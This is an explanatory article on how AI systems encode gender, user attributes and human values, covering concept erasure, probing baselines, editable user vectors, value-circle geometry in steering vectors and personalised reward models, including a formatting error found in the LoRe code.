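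Researchers also choose which analogies to report. Nissim and colleagues describe an error in a paper on racial bias by Manzini and colleagues, who accidentally reversed a question they gave their program. The paper reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but the program had produced the reverse. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases but object to using analogies to measure them. This objection does not apply to the comparisons with crowd workers or with surveys, such as Kozlowski and colleagues', which involve no analogies.

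### What removal can guarantee

Later methods come with proofs, but they prove less than the complete removal of gender information. The method in *LEACE* (2023) gives every category the same average vector while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. After that, no linear classifier can do better than one that always gives the same answer, as measured by the penalties normally used in training. This is because the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average vector, so equal average vectors give equal average scores. The converse also holds. If the average vectors differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to do better.

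A nonlinear classifier may still distinguish groups that a linear one can't. Suppose the vectors for men are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for women are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) contains a similar example, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE has equalised their averages.

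The guarantee has two further limits. It holds for the vectors engineers used to compute the removal but may not hold for new ones, and it applies to the whole population, not to groups within it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the second limit causes a conflict whenever the attribute is linked to the purpose of the vectors.

Invented biographies of surgeons and nurses illustrate the conflict. Suppose that 80 per cent of the men are surgeons and 20 per cent are nurses, and that the women have the opposite proportions. Suppose also that men and women in the same job have the same average on some axis, s for surgeons and n for nurses. The men then average 0.8s + 0.2n overall and the women average 0.2s + 0.8n. These are equal only if s = n, in which case the averages no longer distinguish surgeons from nurses. If men and women have the same overall average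 but surgeons and nurses have different averages, then men and women must differ within at least one of the jobs, and a linear classifier can use that difference to predict gender.

He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and found that, after LEACE, the attribute remained readable within groups in all four image models. In hospital X-rays, a classifier could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

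Nonlinear methods remove more information about an attribute than linear methods do, but with weaker guarantees. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, removed an attribute gradually and tracked how much useful information was lost with it. Less was lost from the vectors of more capable models, which keep different attributes better separated.

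Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress a vector and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus a gender label. Since the second network receives the label, the compressed version doesn't need to contain gender, and training penalises any trace of it. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and no trace remains, the method has removed gender and nothing else. Training may not reach that point. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text, which is false for biographies in which most nurses are women. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is idealised and report that small departures from it did little harm in a simulation.

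Gender is therefore hard to remove partly because of the world that the texts describe. As long as men and women do different jobs, a vector that accurately records somebody's job will also contain evidence of their gender.

### Two poles or more

On an axis from "man" to "woman", moving towards one end always means moving away from the other. The axis also gives the same position to very different words. If masculine and feminine associations had separate scales, "androgynous" might be at (1, 1) and "gravel" at (0, 0), but both have a dot product of 0 with the masculine-to-feminine axis, (−1, 1).

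Researchers often represent other social concepts in the same way. *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning* (Arseniev-Koehler and Foster, 2020) studies what word vectors trained on the *New York Times* encode about body weight, and treats gender, morality, health and social class as "dichotomous concepts". This is a reasonable way to measure stereotypes, since many of them oppose two groups, but it is harder to defend when a system places a person on the axis.

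An attribute with more categories can take up more dimensions. The average vectors of two categories define a line, those of three usually form a triangle, which takes two dimensions, and those of k categories take up to k − 1. The proof in *LEACE* covers any number of categories. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tested their removal method on nearly 22,000 words with three gender labels: male, female and neutral. But the labels came from dividing the usual gender direction into three ranges, so "neutral" was the middle range and the third label added no new information about gender. Removal with two labels can also delete more than one dimension. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention a 2015 blog post by Schmidt, *Rejecting the gender binary*, that proposed removing one dimension for each pair of words.

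Lu, Kay and McKee object to fixed gender categories, however many there are. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that gender has no stable meaning apart from the context that produces it. If Butler is right, adding categories does not solve the problem, because each new one also assumes a stable meaning. Removal methods depend on that assumption. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* acknowledges that its method needs attributes that people can define clearly and agree on, and that this "is not always feasible".

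Removing gender from a set of vectors can therefore succeed without resolving the dispute about categories. If the people labelled male and the people labelled female have the same average vector, a linear classifier cannot recover the labels, but that is no reason to think the labels were right.

### Reading the user of a chatbot

Most chatbots aren't told a user's gender, but they may infer it from what the user writes. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes had accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98, which looks like strong evidence that the model represents these attributes.

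*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) predicted the same attributes without using the model's activations. Simple classifiers trained on counts of short sequences in the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, and every published reading probe was within the margin of error of this result. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute in question, so the text alone was usually enough to predict it.

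His method compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already allows, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe is informative to the extent that it fills it:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.96 fills 92 per cent of the headroom if the floor is 0.5, but only 20 per cent if the floor is 0.95. In the second case, the probe beats the floor by one percentage point, which may be chance. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for most published probes and set it to 1, so the shares are approximate.

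| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white pieces in Othello | 0.80 | 0.74 | None |
| "My" and "your" pieces in Othello | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on comparisons of numbers | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Attributes of a chatbot's user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little to measure |

The baseline for Othello is a program that records who placed each piece but doesn't account for later flips in its colour. The probe for "my" and "your" pieces does far better, so the network must keep track of the flips.

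The high floor for user attributes doesn't refute Yida Chen and colleagues. A probe would score about 0.96 on these conversations whether the model had inferred the user's gender or only retained the words "my husband" in its activations. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

A fairer test would use conversations in which the words that reveal a user's attributes differ from those in the training data. The truth probes passed a similar test when they were trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on translations from Spanish, where the wording of the comparisons doesn't help. For user attributes, the baseline set by Garg's text classifiers fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when he trained them on conversations with another chatbot, GPT-3.5. A probe that still scored near 0.96 after the same change would clearly outperform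 them.

Even then, somebody would have to change the representation to find out whether the model uses it.

### A user vector that can be edited

Holmov, Huang and colleagues made such changes in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026). They start with a conversation, often a real one, then ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the person's income is low, middle or high. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the model's probabilities for each answer. The questions cover 13 attributes, including gender, continent, education, income, political orientation and trust in AI.

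The next step compresses these guesses. One matrix turns the activation at the end of the conversation, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a user vector of 128 numbers. A second matrix converts the user vector back to 4,096 numbers and adds them to the activations of another copy of the model. This copy receives the question but not the conversation, so all its information about the user comes through the user vector. Training adjusts only the two matrices, until the copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the original.

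Probes recovered the model's guesses almost as well from the compressed user vector as from the full activation, in Llama-3.1-8B and two other open models of similar size.

Editing the user vector changed the guesses. To change "male" to "female", for example, the researchers built a steering vector from the average user vectors for the two guesses and added it to the model's activations through the second matrix. Over 86 such edits in Llama, this changed 78 per cent of the answers to the new value, compared with 21 per cent for the same procedure on the raw activations and 13 per cent for a random vector of the same length. In the other two models, editing the user vector also changed more answers than editing the raw activations, by 23 and 13 percentage points.

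These results support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis for user attributes, because both matrices are linear and each edit is a straight step. But the directions are far from separate. Editing one attribute in Llama also changed, on average, 37 per cent of the answers about the other 12, a larger share than editing the raw activations changed for the target attribute itself. If the directions for high income and a university education had a cosine of 0.5, a full step along the first would also be half a step along the second. Some of this spillover may be reasonable, since people with degrees tend to earn more. It is less welcome if correcting a wrong guess about a user's gender also changes the model's guess about her politics.

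The 78 per cent figure also comes from the same kind of multiple-choice question that the matrices were trained on. For attributes such as gender and income, the evidence that an edit changes ordinary responses is weaker. It consists mainly of single examples, such as cheaper travel suggestions after an edit from middle to low income.

Gender has three values in this study: male, female and non-binary. Each pair of values has its own difference vector, so the three values form a triangle rather than a single axis. The researchers chose these categories, and the multiple-choice format makes the model spread its probabilities over those three. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of attributes shapes the vector, which may miss other things the model infers about a person.

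They also tested whether artificial cues are a good substitute for natural conversation. They put a sentence revealing an attribute before an ordinary request and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on new examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, using a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight. Probes trained on the model's guesses in natural conversations scored about 0.7 on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the artificial examples.

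The drop is a reason for caution about any probe trained on conversations that announce the attribute, as Yida Chen and colleagues' role-plays did. It may overstate the problem, though, because the definition of a right answer changed along with the type of conversation. In the artificial examples, the right answer was the attribute the researchers had written into the cue, while in the natural conversations it was the model's guess. A probe could score lower because it failed to find the model's guess, or because the guess disagreed with clues the probe had correctly picked up.

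The same choice of labels determines what the user vector represents. Holmov and colleagues trained the vector to reproduce the model's guesses about the user, which they call its beliefs, and never checked those guesses against the people who wrote the messages. The vector can therefore match the model's beliefs perfectly and still misdescribe the person.

According to the probes, the average user vector represents a man from Europe with a middle income and no politics, although the model is not very confident about any of these. If Ruth asked how to fix a bicycle chain and mentioned nothing about herself, her vector would probably be close to that average. An engineer who read "male" from it would be right about how the model represents Ruth but wrong about her gender. The average probably reflects the conversations the researchers used, so other data could produce a different default user.

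The three models also made similar guesses about users, and these guesses were arranged similarly in their vector spaces. The researchers fitted a rotation and a change of scale between two models' spaces and used them to move user vectors from one model to the other. When the two models' guesses about a user differed, the second model's guess changed to match the first's in 53 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. This makes it less likely that the arrangement is an accident of one training run, but it is not evidence that the guesses are right, because models trained on similar text can share stereotypes as easily as facts.

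### Clusters that match the wording

Recommender systems can also represent people in words, which should make the representation easier to check. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, studied a system in which one language model writes a short profile of a person from their film and television reviews, and a second model predicts the person's ratings from that profile. They averaged the second model's activations over each profile to get a user vector. In a two-dimensional plot, these vectors formed well-separated groups that looked like types of viewer.

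They then checked the groups against what people had reviewed. For 1,500 users, they identified the genre that made up most of the person's reviews: romance for 795, crime for 530 and action for 175. They sorted the vectors into clusters with a standard program. The agreement between clusters and genres was 0.0008, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Romance fans made up between 46 and 59 per cent of every cluster, compared with 53 per cent of all 1,500 users. A probe trained to predict a user's main genre was right 45 per cent of the time, less often than if it had always guessed romance. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that the clusters reflect the wording of the profiles and not the tastes of the people.

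Changing the vectors had no useful effect either. When the researchers pushed the activations from romance towards crime, a probe's estimate that the user preferred crime rose from 6 per cent to 100 per cent. But the average predicted rating of crime titles fell very slightly, and their average place in a list of 330 titles moved by at most 0.2. The paper points out that the method partly guaranteed the probe's reversal, because the researchers had added the same direction that the probe reads. Holmov and colleagues' edits passed a harder test by changing the model's own answers.

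The failure may reflect this recommender more than user vectors in general. Mamie and van den Bergh gave it 100 titles for each of 200 people, one of which the person had chosen. When the recommender was given the descriptions, it ranked the chosen title no better than chance. An older factorisation method that learns to rank titles put the chosen one above about 80 per cent of the others, and ranking by popularity alone put it above about 70 per cent. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the failure to the training, which taught the model to predict star ratings for things that people had already picked. Such a model can do well by learning who gives generous ratings, with little need to learn that one person likes crime and another likes romance.

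## Whether models arrange values as psychologists do

Researchers studying gender mostly test one direction at a time. A set of values allows a stricter test, because the psychologist Shalom Schwartz predicted how basic values relate to one another and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who cares a lot about achievement tends to care about power too, while values on opposite sides conflict. If a language model has a direction for each value, researchers can check how well the angles between those directions match the circle.

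### From the circle to a table of cosines

Schwartz published the theory in 1992 and later refined it to 19 values. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, a study from September 2026, use a version with 20. Twenty equal steps around a circle are 18 degrees each, so the predicted cosine between two values k steps apart is cos(k × 18°). Going one way round from independent thought, for example, gives these predictions:

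| Steps from independent thought | Value | Angle | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent action | 18° | 0.95 |
| 2 | Stimulation | 36° | 0.81 |
| 5 | Power over people | 90° | 0 |
| 10 | Tradition | 180° | −1 |

The theory supplies the order of the values, but their equal spacing is an assumption. Yeste and Rosso (2026) also use equal spacing in *Beyond Independent Labels* and call it one reasonable choice among several.

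The circle comes from questionnaires about what matters to people. A statistical program maps the values so that those with similar patterns of answers are close together. Schwartz's 1992 paper reported tests in 20 countries, and Yeste and Rosso cite later studies as evidence that the circle has broad support across cultures. Abootorabi and colleagues call the arrangement universal but also say that human data reproduce it only approximately. A model that copied people perfectly would therefore probably score below 1. A model's score is hard to judge without a score for human data on the same measure.

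The circle also describes people, whereas a model's vectors come from texts. Two values could have similar vectors because people defend them in similar words, whether or not the same people hold both.

### Twenty value vectors

Abootorabi and colleagues collected about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and one that doesn't. Nearly all came from a public collection of arguments that people had labelled with the values they express. The first answer usually came from the argument, and a language model wrote the second. The researchers used 200 examples for each value. Their simplest method was the subtraction described for the altruism vector.

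They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one. Suppose that four values are at (6, 0), (5, 1), (4, 0) and (5, −1). These points form a circle around (5, 0), but every pair has a cosine of at least 0.92, and (6, 0) and (4, 0), on opposite sides of the circle, have a cosine of exactly 1. Subtracting the average, (5, 0), moves those two to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their cosine becomes −1.

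This centring also guarantees some negative cosines. If 20 vectors of equal length add up to zero, their pairwise cosines average −1/19. A negative cosine between tradition and independent thought is therefore weak evidence by itself. It matters more which pairs have the lowest cosines.

Twenty values form 190 pairs. The researchers ranked the pairs by predicted cosine and by measured cosine, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the base model chose the answer that expressed the target value.

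| Method | What the vector is built from | Gain from steering | Match with circle, base model | Match after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | Activations | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Simple subtraction | Activations | 11.7 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 9.7 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | Outputs | 8.9 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
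| OPT | Outputs | 9.6 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Outputs | 5.5 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| No steering | Activations | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The best method, sparse activation steering, first splits each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It scored 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks (0.51² ≈ 0.26), which is a recognisable but loose match. The match was looser after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, though the researchers compared the two versions of only one model. Larger models matched the circle better than smaller ones in the same family. With simple subtraction, the score rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B one.

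The reported probability of getting 0.51 by chance, less than one in ten trillion, is too low. The calculation assumes the 190 pairs are independent, but they all come from the same 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values many times and recalculating the score each time would give a better estimate.

A more serious problem is that many arguments express several values. The collection's 9,324 arguments yielded about 25,500 examples, so each argument appears under two or three values on average. If an argument for free hospital care helps build the vectors for both caring and equality, those vectors will be similar whatever the model has learned. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test on a selection of examples, about half of which had a single label. The best method's score fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the score without steering fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The match is still well above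 zero, but nobody knows what it would be if every example had only one label.

### Steering that works without the circle

The three output-based methods in the table adjust a vector until the model favors the desired answer. In Qwen, two of them steered about as well as the activation-based methods, but their vectors had almost no relation to the circle.

Suppose the model's choice depends only on the first coordinate of an activation. Adding (1, 5) or (1, −5) then has the same effect on the choice, although the two vectors have a cosine of −0.92. Training on outputs therefore doesn't favor either one. A vector that makes a model choose the "tolerant" answer more often may have little to do with how the model represents tolerance. Subtraction found an arrangement of values in Qwen, so the poor match of the trained vectors doesn't mean that the model has none.

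The comparison is less clear in the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the methods built from outputs gained only 6 to 7.5 points, while three of the four built from activations gained about 18 to 20. The fourth, ODESteer, gained 6.6 points but still scored 0.31 for its match with the circle. How well a method steers is therefore partly separate from how well it matches the circle, though in Llama the two often went together.

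Abootorabi and colleagues also tested whether steering towards one value affects the others as the circle predicts. They steered towards each value in turn and measured how much more or less often the model chose answers expressing the other 19, which gave 380 effects. Some vectors raise nearly every value, and some values rise easily with any vector, so the researchers first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change.

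Steering with vectors built from activations tended to raise values near the target and lower opposite ones. In Qwen, the correlation between a value's closeness to the target and steering's average effect on it was 0.33 to 0.83 for these methods, and 0.08 to 0.20 for methods built from outputs. In Llama, the correlations for methods built from outputs were negative, so steering towards a value tended to raise its opposites more than its neighbours.

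This is better evidence than the angles alone because it concerns what the model chooses, but it is noisy. The researchers held back a tenth of the 200 examples for testing, about 20 questions for each value, so one changed answer moves a result by five percentage points. The overlap between labels is a problem here too, because a test question about one value may come from an argument that helped to build the vector for a neighbouring value.

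### Six moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgement draws on a handful of foundations. One version lists six, which the theory predicts will fall into two groups rather than form a circle. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) tested this, mainly on a small open model, OLMo-2 1B. A separate probe for each foundation learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones with similar length, grammar and topic, and the probe's weights gave a direction. The six directions would nearly coincide if the model only detected that a sentence was about morality, and their cosines would be close to 0 if it treated the foundations as unrelated. Their average cosine was 0.26. The same procedure gave an average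 of 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality.

This comparison depends on the matched neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences instead, the average cosine between the concepts' directions rose to 0.53, because every direction then included the difference from the same neutral text. The moral directions may also be similar partly because sentences about cruelty or betrayal tend to be emotional, and the experiment did not control for emotion.

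There was no sign of the division that the theory predicts. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and the predicted grouping never ranked above fourth. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups but which clustered together in 10 of the model's 16 layers. The test was too weak to confirm the division anyway, because with only ten possible groupings, the predicted one would fit best by chance one time in ten, and the usual threshold is one in twenty.

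The data were also limited. Each probe fitted 2,049 parameters to 32 training pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from hand-written examples. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled pairs, the new directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the originals in the middle and later layers, so the directions are reasonably stable for this set of sentences.

Abootorabi and colleagues did find a division, using a revised list of six foundations that groups care with equality and the other four together. With methods built from activations, the average cosine was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within groups than between them. They report no significance test, and a test that regrouped the foundations would be weak, because six foundations can be split into a pair and a group of four in only 15 ways. The two studies also used different models and texts, so neither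 result refutes the other.

Reblitz-Richardson also built directions for dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. Only about 12 per cent of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, compared with about 4 per cent for the planes of unrelated pairs. The rest may partly reflect the dilemmas' more narrative style. These results don't show whether the two values are incommensurable, because the probes only learned to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text.

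### Who wrote the examples

Both studies relied on text written by language models. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, November 2026) mainly reports no reliable benefit from modelling individual users, but it also tests whether it matters which language model writes the text. The researchers gave two language models identical instructions to write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, such as confidence. They then ran both sets through the same reward model and calculated a direction from each.

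| Concept | Cosine between the two writers' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.67 |

An average cosine of 0.67 is an angle of about 48 degrees. The choice of examples explains little of this angle, because splitting one writer's examples in half gave two directions with a cosine of about 0.95. Both sets of responses were correct on inspection, so neither writer had misunderstood "repetition".

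The directions may include other average differences between the responses, just as the altruism vector could include politeness. Suppose one writer's repetitive responses are longer than its other responses, and the second writer's are shorter. If the first coordinate is repetition and the second is length, the directions might be (1, 1.3) and (1, −1.3). Both point toward more repetition, but their cosine is −0.26. This example is invented, and the real cause may be something other than length.

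In Abootorabi and colleagues' study, people wrote most of the answers that expressed a value, and a Gemma model wrote the neutral ones. Each vector therefore included whatever distinguishes human writing from Gemma's, though centring removes the part that all 20 vectors share. When the researchers had Gemma paraphrase all the text, the score for simple subtraction in Qwen stayed at 0.46. This difference in writing therefore probably doesn't explain the match, but Gemma was then the only writer. If a new writer rotated all 20 directions in the same way, the angles between them would stay the same. Eldagla and colleagues' results make such a uniform rotation unlikely, because changing the writer hardly affected creativity but reversed repetition.

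The moral foundations are more exposed to this problem, since the cosine of 0.26 may partly reflect how Claude writes about wrongdoing. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the work in a larger model with 30 short stories from a set that psychologists had written and validated. For each foundation, the cosine between the direction from the stories and the direction from Claude's sentences was only 0.07 to 0.21. Within Claude's sentences, the same method gave an average cosine of 0.41 between different foundations at a nearby layer. A foundation's direction was thus closer to those of other foundations in the same text than to its own direction in another text. With only five stories for each foundation, the directions were noisy, which probably lowered the agreement.

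Eldagla and colleagues tested only two writers, one reward model and six concepts, most of them stylistic, so the effect could be smaller for values such as tolerance. They advise naming the writer or averaging each direction over several writers.

### Building the circle into a classifier

In July 2026, Yeste and Rosso tested whether the circle could improve a program that reads a sentence and predicts which of 19 values it expresses. They used sentences labelled by human annotators and did not use steering vectors.

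They first added a penalty during the program's training for assigning probability to values far around the circle from the correct ones. The program's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false labels, rose from 0.293 to 0.296, a difference that could be due to chance. A circle with the values in random order scored 0.295. Another version, which gave partial credit for neighbouring values, lowered the score to 0.165.

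They then changed the last step, which turns probabilities into labels, without retraining the program. The new rule slightly favours combinations of neighbouring values and penalises combinations of opposites. For one sentence about power over people, it removed two false labels, dependability and concern for others, which lie on the far side of the circle. The rule changed the labels of about 2.5 per cent of sentences and made the labels slightly more consistent with the circle.

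Performance was unchanged, but Yeste and Rosso had chosen the settings so that it wouldn't drop much. A randomly ordered circle didn't make the labels more consistent. This is limited evidence for the theory, because consistency was measured against the true circle, which only the successful rule followed. The data also left little room for improvement, since only 901 of the 14,569 test sentences expressed more than one value.

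### Survey respondents as value vectors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, turned the answers of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into vectors of ten numbers, one for each value in Schwartz's original list. Each of the 242 survey questions they used has a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each value, and a person's score for a value is the weighted sum of their answers.

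Suppose a question about obedience counts towards conformity and against self-direction, and one about taking risks counts towards stimulation and against security. If Ruth's answers are 0.5 and 1, her vector is 0.5 for conformity, −0.5 for self-direction, 1 for stimulation and −1 for security. Changing one weight changes everybody's vector. If the obedience question also counted towards tradition, Ruth's tradition score would rise even though her answers stayed the same.

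Zhang and colleagues sorted the respondents into five groups. About 24 per cent are in a group with low scores on all ten values. These people may care less about everything, or they may avoid the strongest answers on a survey. Subtracting each person's average from their scores would help separate their priorities from their style of answering.

The description of the largest group, 37 per cent of respondents, is inconsistent. The text describes the group as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table lists its top three values as power, universalism and conformity. Power and universalism are opposites on Schwartz's circle, so one would not expect the same people to rank both so highly.

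The distances between these vectors also don't reflect Schwartz's circular arrangement of the values, because Zhang and colleagues treat the ten values as axes at right angles. Someone who shifts half a point from power to achievement, its neighbour on the circle, therefore moves as far as someone who shifts half a point from power to universalism.

The researchers also gave the survey to 106 language models, under 625 descriptions of the situation. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Their answers also varied little. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of any country's population. Some of this uniformity comes from the method, because a model's vector averages all the answers it might give to each question, whereas a respondent's vector contains one answer to each, including any given carelessly.

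## Whether a person's own vector predicts that person

A vector computed from a person's survey answers describes how that person answered the survey, but it may predict their later choices no better than the average respondent's vector does. To test this, researchers can fit one vector to the person's past choices, a second to everyone's choices pooled together, and a third to a stranger's choices, then count how often each correctly predicts the person's held-out choices. If all three are right 67 per cent of the time, fitting a vector to that person has not improved the predictions. The vector may only reflect preferences that most people share, such as preferring clear answers to muddled ones.

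### Personal weights on chatbot answers

Eldagla and colleagues made this comparison with two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot responses, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and Community Alignment comes from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, half of whom had judged at least 225 pairs of responses.

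They used a low-rank reward model, in which users share a few scoring directions and differ in the weights they give them, but they split each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. In the earlier example, Ruth's weights for brevity and warmth were (3, 1) and Omar's were (1, 1). If the shared part is (2, 1), Ruth's personal part is (1, 0) and Omar's is (−1, 0). Setting every personal part to zero leaves one reward for everybody, so the resulting change in accuracy measures what the personal parts contribute.

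On Community Alignment, the personal parts contributed −0.0007, a loss of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The standard deviation over repeated runs was 0.0019, so an average gain of one percentage point would have been easy to detect. The researchers also found no gain when they removed the penalty that keeps the personal parts small, or when they looked only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. PRISM, which has about a tenth as much data per person, showed no reliable gain either. In both collections, a person's own direction predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's did.

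The researchers also tried adapting the model to new users. They fitted it to 140 people, froze the shared directions, and learned only a personal part for each of 60 others.

| Pairs judged by the new user | Accuracy with the shared part only | Accuracy with a personal part added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting never beat giving a newcomer the shared direction. The losses were about as large as the variation between runs, or somewhat larger, so some of them may be chance. The shared direction did improve on the pretrained reward model the researchers started from, which was right only 63.8 per cent of the time for the same people. A shared direction also predicted the choices of people it was not fitted to. When the researchers split 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the first half's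 direction predicted the second half's choices 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the second half's own direction.

A method that could not detect personal preferences would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on preferences they had planted. They invented 60 users, each of whom liked some qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. A user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. In a second test, they took the real PRISM vectors, removed any existing preference along one direction, and planted opposite preferences in two groups of users. Accuracy rose from 54 per cent without the planted preferences to 83 per cent with them, although each user supplied only about 15 pairs.

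These controls show that the method can detect personal preferences, but not that it can detect weak ones. Two groups with exactly opposite tastes are about the easiest case to detect, and the weaker of the planted signals was still half as large as the typical difference between a chosen response and a rejected one. Even so, the method matched only about half of the invented users to their own direction. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or encoded differently.

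### The formatting error in LoRe

Their results contradict those of LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, so they ran LoRe's released code. It predicted about 98 per cent of held-out choices, which is far too high for this kind of data. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected text. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by punctuation alone, without learning anyone's preferences. The held-out pairs had the same defect, so testing on them did not reveal it. When both responses were formatted alike, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained reward model.

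The April 2025 version of the LoRe paper reports 71.0 per cent accuracy on PRISM, not 98, against 62.5 per cent for a single shared reward. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team said in private correspondence that the formatting error accounted for the difference between the two groups' results. It is less clear how the error would produce a gap between LoRe and the shared reward, because a shared reward trained on the same text could learn to detect brackets just as easily. However, LoRe was exactly as accurate for new users, who supplied fewer than four examples each on average, as for the users it was trained on. This fits the formatting explanation, because equal accuracy would be surprising if LoRe depended on knowing individual tastes.

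LoRe mostly memorised its training pairs on the corrected Community Alignment data. It predicted 99.5 per cent of the choices it was trained on but only about 61 per cent of new ones, roughly three points less than the pretrained model.

### Studies that found a gain

Most of the evidence that personal weights help comes from simulated users. Bose and colleagues built 2,000 of them, each with preferences set by a weighted average of ten existing reward models' scores. LoRe assumes people's preferences have exactly this form. When the simulated users differed most, LoRe predicted 93.8 per cent of their choices, compared with 86.4 per cent for a shared reward. When they were nearly alike, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

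Barreto and colleagues gave each of their simulated users a liking or a dislike for 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. From ten examples per person, their model predicted about 70 per cent of the choices of 500 new users, more than a reward shared by all users did. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples as text, did no better than guessing. These simulated users never hesitate or change their minds, so studies like this one show that the methods work when people have stable tastes of the assumed form.

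Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, report one of the largest gains in accuracy, but the targets were seven attributes, such as humour and scientific rigour, rather than people. Their reward model combines several specialised scorers, called experts, which are trained to differ from one another. Reweighting the experts using 50 examples raised accuracy by 25.8 points, to 72.1 per cent. With simulated people, who each mix several tastes, the gain was 2.5 points, and two similar models without the specialised experts lost accuracy.

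In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to simulated driving and robot tasks. They learned shared preference directions without knowing who had given which judgement, then fitted a new user's weights from answers to a few questions. They also observed that an older method, VPL, can collapse, which means the model learns to ignore the variable that represents the user. Personal information would not improve a collapsed model's predictions even if people differed greatly.

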